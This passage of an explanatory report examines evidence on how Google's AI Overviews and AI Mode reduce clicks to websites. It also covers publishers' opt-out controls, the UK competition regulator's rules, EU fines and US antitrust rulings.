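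The Pew researchers later adjusted for the length and wording of searches and for each person's habits, and the gap remained (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*). Their model implies that with an overview, the odds of a click are roughly half as high on a very short search and about 30% lower on a ten-word search with a noun and a verb. They say they can't make causal claims, because the model can't adjust for everything a person had in mind.

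Pew also had to reconstruct what people saw by running the same searches again in April. Some summaries may have appeared or vanished in the meantime. If a website had dropped out of the results by then, Pew would have counted a real click on it as someone leaving Google for a different site.

### Why a single site can't use Pew's figures

Take a site with 100,000 search appearances whose click-through rate falls from 15% to 8%. Its clicks fall from 15,000 to 8,000, a loss of 47%. But that assumes every one of its appearances is on a page with an AI summary. If only some are, and the rate stays at 15% for the others, the loss is smaller:

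| Share of appearances with a summary | Clicks | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15,000 | None |
| 18%, the average in Pew's data | 13,740 | 8% |
| 60%, as for searches in Pew's data that began with a question word | 10,800 | 28% |
| All | 8,000 | 47% |

This table applies Pew's percentages to a single site, but they cover all the results on a page. Pew's 15% is the share of visits to a results page that led to a click on any result, and all the sites on the page share those clicks. A site in first place gets many more of them than a site in eighth. A site's loss also depends on whether the overview answers the question fully and whether it links to the site.

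### What the experiments found

To measure the effect of AI Overviews, researchers need to show them to some people and hide them from others at random. Agarwal and Sen did this in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026) with 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer. Participants installed a browser extension in January 2026 and kept it for two weeks. For one group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95% of the people in that group and the group with unaltered results noticed no change or weren't sure.

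Overviews appeared, or would have appeared, for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who could see them made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, 38% fewer than the 0.61 made by people who couldn't. With overviews, 72% of these searches led to no outside click, compared with 54% without them. On other searches, the two groups behaved almost alike, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference.

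The researchers revised their results in June to a 39.8% fall in clicks and a 34.5% rise in zero-click searches, PPC Land reported. Clicks on ads did not change measurably in either version.

The sites at the top of the page lost the most. When an overview appeared above all the other results, the first ordinary result got 0.12 clicks per search instead of 0.23. Overviews further down the page made no difference to clicks. However, Google chooses where to put each overview, so the searches with lower overviews may also have been of a different kind.

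Across all searches, including those without an overview, clicks fell 19%, from 0.64 to 0.52 per search. This is a better estimate of the effect on the web as a whole than the 38%, though the participants were not typical of all Google users. They came from a site that pays people to take part in studies, and they had to browse regularly to qualify. The experiment also left out phones and ended three months before the May overhaul, so it doesn't cover the overviews that now open at full length.

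Stephanie Wang and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 1,100 people. Removing AI Overviews and AI Mode raised the click-through rate by 8.8 percentage points, according to a summary by Lazuk (2026), *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"*. The first experiment found a similar effect: hiding overviews raised the share of searches with a click from 40% to 50%.

Both teams also sent some people to AI Mode whenever they searched. In Wang's experiment, this lowered the click-through rate by 18.8 points and reduced clicks to news sites, Reddit and Wikipedia. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people made 0.36 clicks per search in AI Mode, even though a whole conversation counted as one search. That result is less reliable because many participants in the AI Mode group dropped out or installed tools to get around it. Neither experiment shows what happens when people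 choose AI Mode themselves, perhaps for questions that suit it.

Radsch argued in *No Cure Without Evidence?* (2026) that overviews don't benefit users, because people in the first experiment were just as satisfied without them. But people who saw overviews may have saved a few seconds per search without noticing.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that as many as 68% of US Google searches ended without a visit to a website in the first four months of 2026. This is the best-known zero-click figure, and it comes from the research company SparkToro, which used data from Similarweb. AI answers can't be responsible for all of these searches, because half of all searches in the first experiment ended without a click even when people saw no overviews.

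### What Wikipedia lost

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses the launch of Google's AI Overviews as a natural experiment. Google launched the feature in the US in May 2024 but not in Germany or France that year. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US, while most readers of the German and French editions are in Europe, so the study compares the same articles in different languages before and after the launch.

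For the 499,927 articles in the English–German comparison, the calculation works like this:

- Average monthly visits from search engines to an English article fell from 4,222 to 3,559, leaving 84.3% of the earlier level.
- Visits to the German version fell from 624 to 557, leaving 89.2%.
- 84.3 ÷ 89.2 = 0.945, so English traffic fell about 5.5% relative to German.

The French comparison gave a fall of 4.8%. Together, the two results suggest that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million search visits a month.

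The loss is much smaller than in the experiments, partly because most of Wikipedia's English readers were outside the US and many searches had no overview. If all of the loss came from American readers, and they accounted for 40% of search visits, their visits would have fallen by about 13%. Wikipedia may also be unusual, since AI Overviews cite it more often than almost any other site.

The method assumes that English and German traffic would have followed similar trends if Google had not launched overviews. The researchers found no clear sign of a problem before the launch, but a moderate difference afterwards could make the result statistically uncertain. A comparison with Japanese, over a shorter period, gave a much larger fall of 16.5%, so the choice of language matters. Google disputes the measure of referrals, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*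 (Southern, 2026). One weakness is that Wikipedia's public data combine referrals from Google with those from other search engines.

Wikipedia doesn't sell ads, but the researchers estimated that an ordinary publisher might earn $9 to $31 per thousand page views. At those rates, the site that lost 7,000 clicks in the earlier example would lose about $63 to $216.

### Publishers' own figures

Publishers can measure their losses directly, including since the May overhaul. Ziff Davis, a large digital publisher, said its unpaid visits from Google had fallen by about 37% (Southern, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*, November 2026). The figure doesn't show how much of the fall was due to AI.

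DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the UK competition regulator that click-through rates fell by as much as 89% in 2025, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). That figure is the worst case rather than the average, and a fall in click-through rate is not the same as a fall in visits. Xu and colleagues cite a survey of premium publishers by the trade group Digital Content Next, which found a much smaller median fall of 10% in Google referrals over eight weeks in mid-2025.

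One site opted out of Google's AI features to test how much it depended on them. It estimated that AI Overviews and AI Mode had sent it 21% of its Google clicks (Southern, 2026, *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*). Its ordinary listings may have gained some clicks after it opted out. The test shows what a site gives up by leaving while Google still shows overviews to searchers, so it can't show how many clicks the site would get if Google had no overviews.

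From strongest to weakest, the evidence about what AI answers do to traffic ranks like this:

| Evidence | What it can show | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiments by Agarwal and Sen and by Wang and colleagues | Whether AI features cause people to click less | Volunteers may not behave like all users |
| Wikipedia comparison by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan | The effect of a real launch on one very large site | Other things may have affected the languages differently |
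| Browsing data from Pew Research Center | That people click less on pages with summaries | Those pages answer different kinds of question |
| Publishers' reports | How much traffic a publisher lost | They can't isolate the cause |

### Google's case

Google argues that AI features lead people to search more, that clicks from these features are of better quality, and that total traffic to websites has been steady. Extra searches could make up for fewer clicks per search. Based on the averages from the first experiment, people would have to search 23% more to produce the same number of clicks (0.64 ÷ 0.52 = 1.23).

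The experiment found no clear increase in the number of searches. People with overviews made about 98 searches in two weeks, compared with 93 for people without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They still made fewer clicks from searches that triggered an overview, about 16 instead of 23.5. Two weeks may be too short for people to develop new search habits, so the experiment doesn't rule out a slower increase.

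Agarwal and Sen later looked at the quality of visits by comparing how long people stayed on websites and how often they left quickly. They found no difference between people who saw overviews and people who didn't. This is evidence against Google's claim, at least for desktop users in the US.

Google's statements about click numbers are harder to test. In 2025 it said Search as a whole sent websites billions of clicks a day. In July 2026, Pichai told investors that AI features were sending "billions of clicks to websites every week".

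The second figure covers only part of Search, and it covers a week rather than a day. It also includes clicks on overview links by people who would otherwise have clicked an ordinary result. If AI features sent 3 billion clicks a week, that would be about 430 million a day, which could be a small share of Google's total. The loss of ordinary clicks could be much larger.

"Billions a day" is also compatible with very different outcomes. Google's 5 trillion searches a year come to about 13.7 billion a day. If people everywhere clicked as often as those in the first experiment, the daily totals would be:

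- With overviews hidden: 13.7 billion × 0.64 = 8.8 billion clicks
- With ordinary Google Search: 13.7 billion × 0.52 = 7.1 billion clicks
- With every search in AI Mode: 13.7 billion × 0.36 = 4.9 billion clicks

Google could truthfully claim "billions of clicks" in all three cases, although websites would get 44% fewer in the last case than in the first.

Google could settle much of the argument by publishing monthly totals of searches and clicks to outside websites since 2023. The click figures would need to separate ordinary results, AI Overviews and AI Mode, and exclude clicks to Google's own services, such as YouTube. A breakdown by country and type of site would show whether some sites had lost heavily even if the total was steady. To measure the effect of AI itself, Google could run its own randomised test for several months and publish how many websites each group visited.

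### The October 2026 link changes

On 15 October, Google announced more links in its AI answers in Budaraju (2026), in *More ways to connect with the web from Search*. It had already made one round of changes in May, which Budaraju (2026), in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, also presented as a way to help people find websites. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Updates Links In AI Mode & AI Overviews Again*, lists the October changes:

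- AI Overviews and AI Mode have more links, some of them higher up in the answer.
- For some searches, Google shows one or two links to the page it thinks the person needs.
- Links to related articles have a more prominent design.
- Rows of timely articles appear in more regions and languages.
- In a test, the names of video creators and publishers in AI Mode are now links.

The links in that test first lead to a profile page on Google, so they may not help a publisher's traffic much. *Google adds more inline links across AI Search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) notes that not every change applies to both AI features.

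No public data shows whether the changes worked. Schwartz wrote that Google's efforts to drive clicks seem to "continue to fail", but this was his impression. When he asked Google for data on clicks from AI features, it said it would "introduce additional metrics over time".

In the first experiment, Agarwal and Sen found that links inside overviews produced about 8% of clicks. If that share applies to searches with an overview, those links got about 0.03 clicks per search (0.38 × 0.08). To make up the missing 0.23 clicks, they would have to get about nine times as many clicks without taking any from the ordinary results. Moving the links higher might help, but a ninefold increase from a new design seems unlikely.

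### Which sites lose most

The sites most at risk are those that answer questions an overview can answer just as well. None of these studies compares lost clicks by subject, so the last column of this table is partly a judgement based on how often overviews appear:

| Kind of site | Evidence | Likely exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Overviews appeared for 96.4% of long health questions in September 2026, and for 84% of searches about baby care and pregnancy in an earlier study | High |
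| How-to guides | Summaries appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word, according to Pew Research Center | High |
| Reference | Wikipedia lost about 5% of its search visits in the first months of overviews | High for simple facts, lower for long articles |
| Breaking news | Overviews appeared for 13.7% of trending searches, according to Xu and colleagues | Lower, but AI Mode reduced clicks to news sites in Wang's experiment |
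| Well-known brands | People who search for a site by name usually want to visit it | Lower |

A large news site can belong in several rows, because its report on this morning's election may lose few readers while its guide to removing wine stains loses most of them.

Small publishers lost 60% of their referral traffic in two years, according to *A 2026 study of search behavior* (Kalau, 2026). The figure doesn't separate AI from other causes.

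Some sites may benefit. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research by Zhang and colleagues, which found that Reddit communities had more comments and commenters after AI Overviews arrived. Overviews often link to Reddit, which usually doesn't rank among the top ordinary results, so they may have given it visibility that Wikipedia already had.

### Telling AI apart from other causes

A site's traffic can fall for several reasons at once, but each tends to leave a different pattern in its records:

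| Cause | What the site would probably see |
|---|---|
| AI answers replace visits | Similar rankings and appearances, but fewer clicks, mainly on searches with an overview |
| Google ranks the site lower | Worse positions, and fewer clicks even on searches without an overview |
| People ask a chatbot instead of Google | Fewer appearances, with a similar click-through rate |
| Social networks send fewer readers | Fewer visits overall, with little change in visits from Google |

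Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research that found people who start using chatbots do less ordinary searching and visit smaller websites less. A publisher could therefore lose Google traffic to ChatGPT even if Google had never added AI answers.

Search visits to the English Wikipedia articles fell by almost 16%, but visits to the German versions fell by 11% without AI Overviews. A simple before-and-after comparison of the English figures would therefore attribute about three times as much of the loss to overviews as the comparison with German supports.

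Business Insider's search traffic also fell, by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review, and it cut 21% of its staff. AI Overviews launched in the US in May 2024, about two-thirds of the way through that period, so they can't explain the earlier part of the fall. To estimate how much of the fall they caused, Business Insider would need to compare clicks before and after the launch on searches where its ranking stayed the same, and check which of those searches had gained an overview.

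## What can websites, regulators and courts do about it?

A website can now keep its pages out of Google's AI answers and still appear in the ordinary results. Google released the setting that allows this worldwide at the end of August 2026, about three months after the UK's competition regulator ordered it to offer such a choice. US courts have dismissed the main antitrust suits by publishers, and the European Union is investigating. No regulator or court appears to have made Google pay websites for using their pages in AI answers.

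### What a site can switch off

Until June 2026, a site could not leave AI Overviews without also damaging its ordinary listing. It could block Googlebot, Google's main crawler, in its robots.txt file, which tells crawlers what they may read. But Googlebot also collects pages for the ordinary results, so the site would lose most of its visibility in Search. The milder `nosnippet` tag keeps a page's text out of AI Overviews but also removes the description under the page's ordinary link, as Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* explains.

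Google-Extended, another instruction in robots.txt, stops Google from using a site's pages to train future Gemini models or to ground answers in the Gemini app. It has no effect on AI Overviews or AI Mode.

The new setting is in Search Console, under "Search generative AI". PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* says that owners can include or exclude a site, and that sites are included by default. The setting covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover. Google promised in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* not to use the choice as a ranking signal in the rest of Search.

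| Control | What it stops | Cost in ordinary search | Can the site leave AI answers and stay in the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking Googlebot | Google reading the pages | Pages disappear or become bare links | No |
| `noindex` | Google listing the page | The page disappears | No |
| `nosnippet` | Google showing any text from the page | The link has no description | Yes, with a weaker listing |
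| `max-snippet` or `data-nosnippet` | Long extracts, or passages the site has marked | A shorter or different description | Only in part |
| Google-Extended | Training of future Gemini models, and grounding in the Gemini app | None | No |
| Search generative AI setting | Use in AI Overviews, AI Mode and Discover's AI features | None, according to Google | Yes |

The setting doesn't apply to the Gemini app, as 9to5Google noted, so a publisher that wants to leave both needs Google-Extended as well.

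Google first offered the setting on 17 June, only to UK sites, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Deep Dive On Google Search Generative AI Controls*. Owners can choose a different setting for part of a site if they have registered that part separately in Search Console, so a newspaper could withhold its recipes but not its news reports. Google released the setting worldwide at the end of August, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live*.

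### Why leaving may not help

When a site opts out of AI Overviews, Google can still write an overview from other sites' pages. The site loses its links in the overview, which still draws clicks away from the site's ordinary listing.

Suppose ten similar recipe sites share all the clicks from 1,000 searches that produce an overview. The click rates measured by Agarwal and Sen would give roughly these results:

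- If all ten stay, each gets 38 clicks, about three of them from links in the overview.
- If one leaves, it gets 35 clicks, because it loses those three.
- If all ten leave and the overview disappears, each gets 61 clicks.

Each site does better by staying, although all ten would do better if they left together. In this example Google has no other sources, but in reality it could probably find the same recipes on Reddit or YouTube. Publishers that organise a joint boycott also risk breaking competition law.

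A site that offers something unusual is in a stronger position. If only one site has tested 40 air fryers, Google can't easily replace that site's test results, and readers who want them may have to visit the site.

Sites deciding whether to leave can now see how many clicks they would put at risk. On 1 December, Google added clicks and groups of related searches to Search Console's AI reports, which previously counted only appearances, according to *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026).

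### What the UK requires

Under a 2024 law, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can designate a large technology company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity. It can then set rules for how the company behaves there, without first proving that the company broke the law. If the company ignores the rules, the CMA can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The CMA designated Google for general search in October 2025.

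The rules on publishers' content followed on 3 June 2026, in the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). They apply to anyone who puts content on the web, not just news companies, and have three parts:

- **Control.** Sites must be able to withhold their pages from Google's AI answers and from AI training. Google must not lower their ordinary ranking for doing so.
- **Information.** Google must explain how it uses sites' content, report appearances and clicks in AI features, and label visits from those features so that sites can judge their value.
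- **Attribution.** Google must take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately, and give readers a clear way to reach them.

Most of this took effect on 3 December, two days after Google added the click data. Google has until 3 March 2027 to let sites withhold individual pages from grounding.

The rules cover AI answers shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is. UK law therefore gives an American newspaper the right to stay out of AI Overviews shown in Manchester, but not those shown in Chicago. Google has chosen to offer the opt-out setting everywhere, though it could presumably withdraw it outside the UK. The CMA also banned Google from punishing a site in other countries for using the UK control.

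Google had argued that page-level controls would require constant recrawling and make Search less consistent. The CMA found no evidence that they would need more crawling and noted that Google already offers such controls for other purposes. Google also objected to letting sites keep their pages out of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular job, warning that this could make its systems worse at judging how relevant those pages are. The CMA expected only a modest effect and included fine-tuning in the controls, partly because Google could otherwise have trained its models on pages it could no longer use for grounding.

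Publishers didn't get everything they wanted either. Google doesn't have to offer separate choices for AI Overviews and AI Mode, or remove content that its models have already been trained on. It may still use open-source datasets that contain pages from sites that have opted out.

Many publishers wanted Google to use one crawler for ordinary search and another for AI. They could then block the second and check their server records to see whether it had visited. With an opt-out setting, they have to trust Google to respect their choice after Googlebot has copied the page. The CMA thought separate crawlers would be about as effective but cost more, because Googlebot accounted for about half of all web crawling in May 2025. It also pointed out that someone would still have to check what Google did with the pages internally. For now, that check depends mainly on Google's reports to the CMA,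 which are due every six months in the first year.

A second set of rules, from 17 June, covers ranking. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features, and to be open about how it does so. This gives sites grounds to object to unfair treatment, but it doesn't guarantee them a place in AI answers.

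### What the European Union is doing

The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025 into how Google uses publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode. It was concerned that publishers couldn't refuse this use without risking their place in Search, and that Google might not be paying them fairly. The investigation also covers Google's use of YouTube creators' videos to train AI. CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026) suggested that the new opt-out could help Google with regulators. The opt-out addresses the concern about refusal, but not payment or the use of YouTube videos. The Commission does not appear to have announced a decision.

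Two fines from July 2026 came under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules in advance for the largest platforms. They total €890 million, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*, reported them on 23 July. Law360's *Google Fined €890M By EU For Restricting Competition* describes what each was for:

- Google favoured its own services in search results.
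- Google restricted app developers from telling users about cheaper offers outside its Play app store.

Google appealed both fines in October, and Alphabet recorded a $1.0 billion charge for them, Rijo reported. Neither was for using publishers' pages in AI answers. The first fine could still affect AI Mode if Google uses AI Mode to promote its own shopping or hotel services over competitors'.

Also in July, the Commission ordered Google to share search data with other search engines and to open Android to rival AI services. Under the Digital Markets Act, this data includes what people search for and which results they click. A smaller search engine could use it to improve how it ranks results. That might eventually give websites another source of visitors, but it wouldn't change what Google does with their pages.

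Google announced on 29 September that it had appealed against the EU order to share search data, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. It objects that it would have to hand over private search histories "without sufficient anonymization" (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). This is a serious concern, because a person's searches can identify them even without a name attached. An appeal doesn't suspend an EU order unless the court agrees.

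### The US search case

In his September 2025 remedies ruling on Google's search monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta banned exclusive deals for distributing Search, Chrome and the Gemini app. Google can still pay Apple or Samsung to feature its products, but it can't pay them to shut out competing search engines or AI assistants. Mehta later limited default deals to one year. Google must also share some of its search index and data on users' behaviour with qualified competitors, potentially including makers of AI assistants, but it doesn't have to sell Chrome.

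Mehta included the Gemini app to stop Google from using the same tactics to dominate AI assistants, but this does little for websites that lose readers to AI Overviews. The US government and the states had also asked him to make Google let publishers opt out of its AI products, and he declined. Google and the government both appealed in early 2026.

### The publishers' lawsuits

Chegg, which sells online study help, sued Google in February 2025. Penske Media, the owner of Rolling Stone, Variety and Billboard, followed in September. Both said AI Overviews had reduced their traffic and revenue.

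They relied on antitrust law, though they could have argued instead that Google was copying their work. They claimed that a publisher that wanted Google's search traffic also had to supply content for its AI answers. Lawyers call this reciprocal dealing, in which a powerful company makes one exchange conditional on another. Google has publicly defended AI Overviews, saying that people find Search more helpful and discover a wider range of sites.

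Mehta dismissed both cases on 30 September 2026. He wrote that the companies had shown only an "expectation" that Google would send them visitors in return for free content, and that "an expectation is not an agreement" (Bryant, 2026, *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*). *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) includes a quotation that the claims failed "to get out of the starting gate".

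The old exchange of free pages for visitors therefore gave these publishers no antitrust claim when Google changed what it gave in return. According to Rao (2026), in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*, Mehta added that the court was not "unsympathetic", but that Congress or regulators might be better placed to act.

| Publisher | Main argument | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Penske Media | Google ties search traffic to the supply of content for AI | Dismissed on 30 September 2026 |
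| Chegg | The same, with losses for its study service | Dismissed on 30 September 2026 |
| Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers | Similar antitrust claims by local newspaper publishers | Dismissed in March 2026 |

It isn't clear whether Penske or Chegg has appealed. Publishers can now opt out of AI answers and stay in Search, so those bringing a new suit on the same theory would also have to show that this isn't a real choice.

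Copyright law offers another route, but it is uncertain too. US law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". In June 2025, two federal judges in California found that Anthropic's and Meta's use of books to train AI models was fair use on the facts of those cases. Neither case was about a search engine that fetches an article and answers a question from it. Such an answer competes more directly with the article, which could weaken a fair use defence. But copyright protects an author's wording rather than the facts, so a short answer in new words may not infringe it at all.

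### Who gets paid

Google pays for some content. It reportedly agreed in early 2024 to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its posts, and in January 2025 it made a deal for the Associated Press to supply news to the Gemini app. In December 2025 it announced a pilot that pays publishers, including The Guardian, The Washington Post and Der Spiegel, and tests AI features on their Google News pages. These are separate agreements with large suppliers, and Google does not appear to have a general scheme for paying every site it uses in an AI Overview.

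After the Penske ruling, publishers had few options beyond such deals, according to a report by The Information that Rao cites. The UK opt-out is supposed to help them negotiate by letting them refuse. Several publishers told the CMA that this wouldn't be enough while AI Overviews are so prominent, and the Daily Mail's owner, DMG Media, wanted faster work on fair payment terms.

Sarah Cardell, chief executive of the CMA, told a House of Lords committee in July that the regulator was ready to take further measures, including on payment, if publishers didn't get a fair exchange. The CMA would first have to require Google to offer fair terms. If Google broke that requirement and other remedies failed, the CMA could ask each side for a final offer and choose one. Both sides would have a reason to make moderate offers, because the CMA would probably reject the less reasonable figure.

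Publishers have also tried to act together. Really Simple Licensing, which several internet companies launched in 2025, lets a site state its price in a form that crawlers can read, and a linked organisation can negotiate for many sites at once. The scheme only works if AI companies agree to follow it. One response to the CMA proposed compulsory licensing, arguing that a 2019 EU law had given news publishers a right to charge for their content but not enough bargaining power to use it.

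A rough calculation suggests what compensation might cost. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, websites lost 0.23 clicks for each search with an overview. At $9 to $31 in advertising revenue per thousand page views, the range used in the Wikipedia study, the loss per search would be:

- Low estimate: 0.23 × $9 ÷ 1,000 = 0.2 cents
- High estimate: 0.23 × $31 ÷ 1,000 = 0.7 cents

Google earns about 5 cents per search on average, so the payments would take roughly 4% to 14% of that for each search with an overview. Google could probably afford payments of this size, though the estimate is based on one page view per lost click and leaves out lost subscriptions, which could matter more than ads to some newspapers. Deciding who should get the payments would be harder, because an overview may draw on several pages and repeat facts that appear on hundreds of others.

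### Should the law require choice or payment?

Supporters of compulsory rules argue that websites can't bargain freely with a company that controls most of their search traffic. A newspaper can block a small AI company's crawler and lose very little, but for years it couldn't keep its articles out of AI Overviews without damaging its listings on Google. Google announced that it was developing the opt-out only after the CMA proposed in January 2026 to make one compulsory. Google may also gain an unfair advantage over other AI companies if it gets content through Search that those companies have to pay for.

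Google and its supporters object that answers could get worse if careful publishers leave and poorer sources stay. They also argue that rules that apply only to Google could restrict it more than its AI rivals, which also use websites' content. Google also complained of "free-riding" by publishers that might accept grounding, which brings them visitors, while refusing the training that makes the AI possible.

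The case for requiring Google to let sites opt out is stronger. Google has already released an opt-out worldwide, so the burden can't be prohibitive, and a site that opts out gives up its own links in AI answers. If many good sites left, the answers might get worse, but that would also show how much Google depends on those sites and give it a reason to offer them better terms.

Compulsory payment is harder to justify as a general rule. It could favour large publishers with lawyers over small sites, and platforms may respond by dropping the content. After Canada passed a law in 2023 making platforms pay for news, Google agreed to contribute C$100 million a year, but Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there. Compulsory payment makes more sense if the opt-out gives publishers no real bargaining power. The UK should produce the first useful evidence, because Google has to tell the CMA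 how many publishers use the controls, and the CMA plans to monitor whether more of them get deals.

### Decisions still to come

| Decision | Where it stands | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| UK controls for single pages | Due by 3 March 2027 | A site could withhold one article from AI answers without withholding a whole section |
| UK rules on payment | The CMA may start work if the opt-out falls short | Google might have to offer publishers fair terms |
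| UK choice of search provider | The CMA is studying responses to its September proposal | Android and Chrome users could switch more easily, which might reduce websites' dependence on Google |
| EU investigation of AI answers | Open since December 2025 | The Commission could fine Google or make it change its terms for publishers |
| Google's appeal against the two EU fines | Filed in October 2026 | A win for Google could cancel the fines and weaken the ban on favouring its own services |
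| Google's appeal against sharing search data | Announced in September 2026 | A win could keep the data from rival search engines |
| Appeals in the US search case | Filed in early 2026 | A higher court could loosen or tighten the limits on Google's deals and the data-sharing order |

Only the controls for single pages have a fixed date. The European appeals could take years. The Commission fined Google in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court didn't reject the company's final appeal until September 2024.
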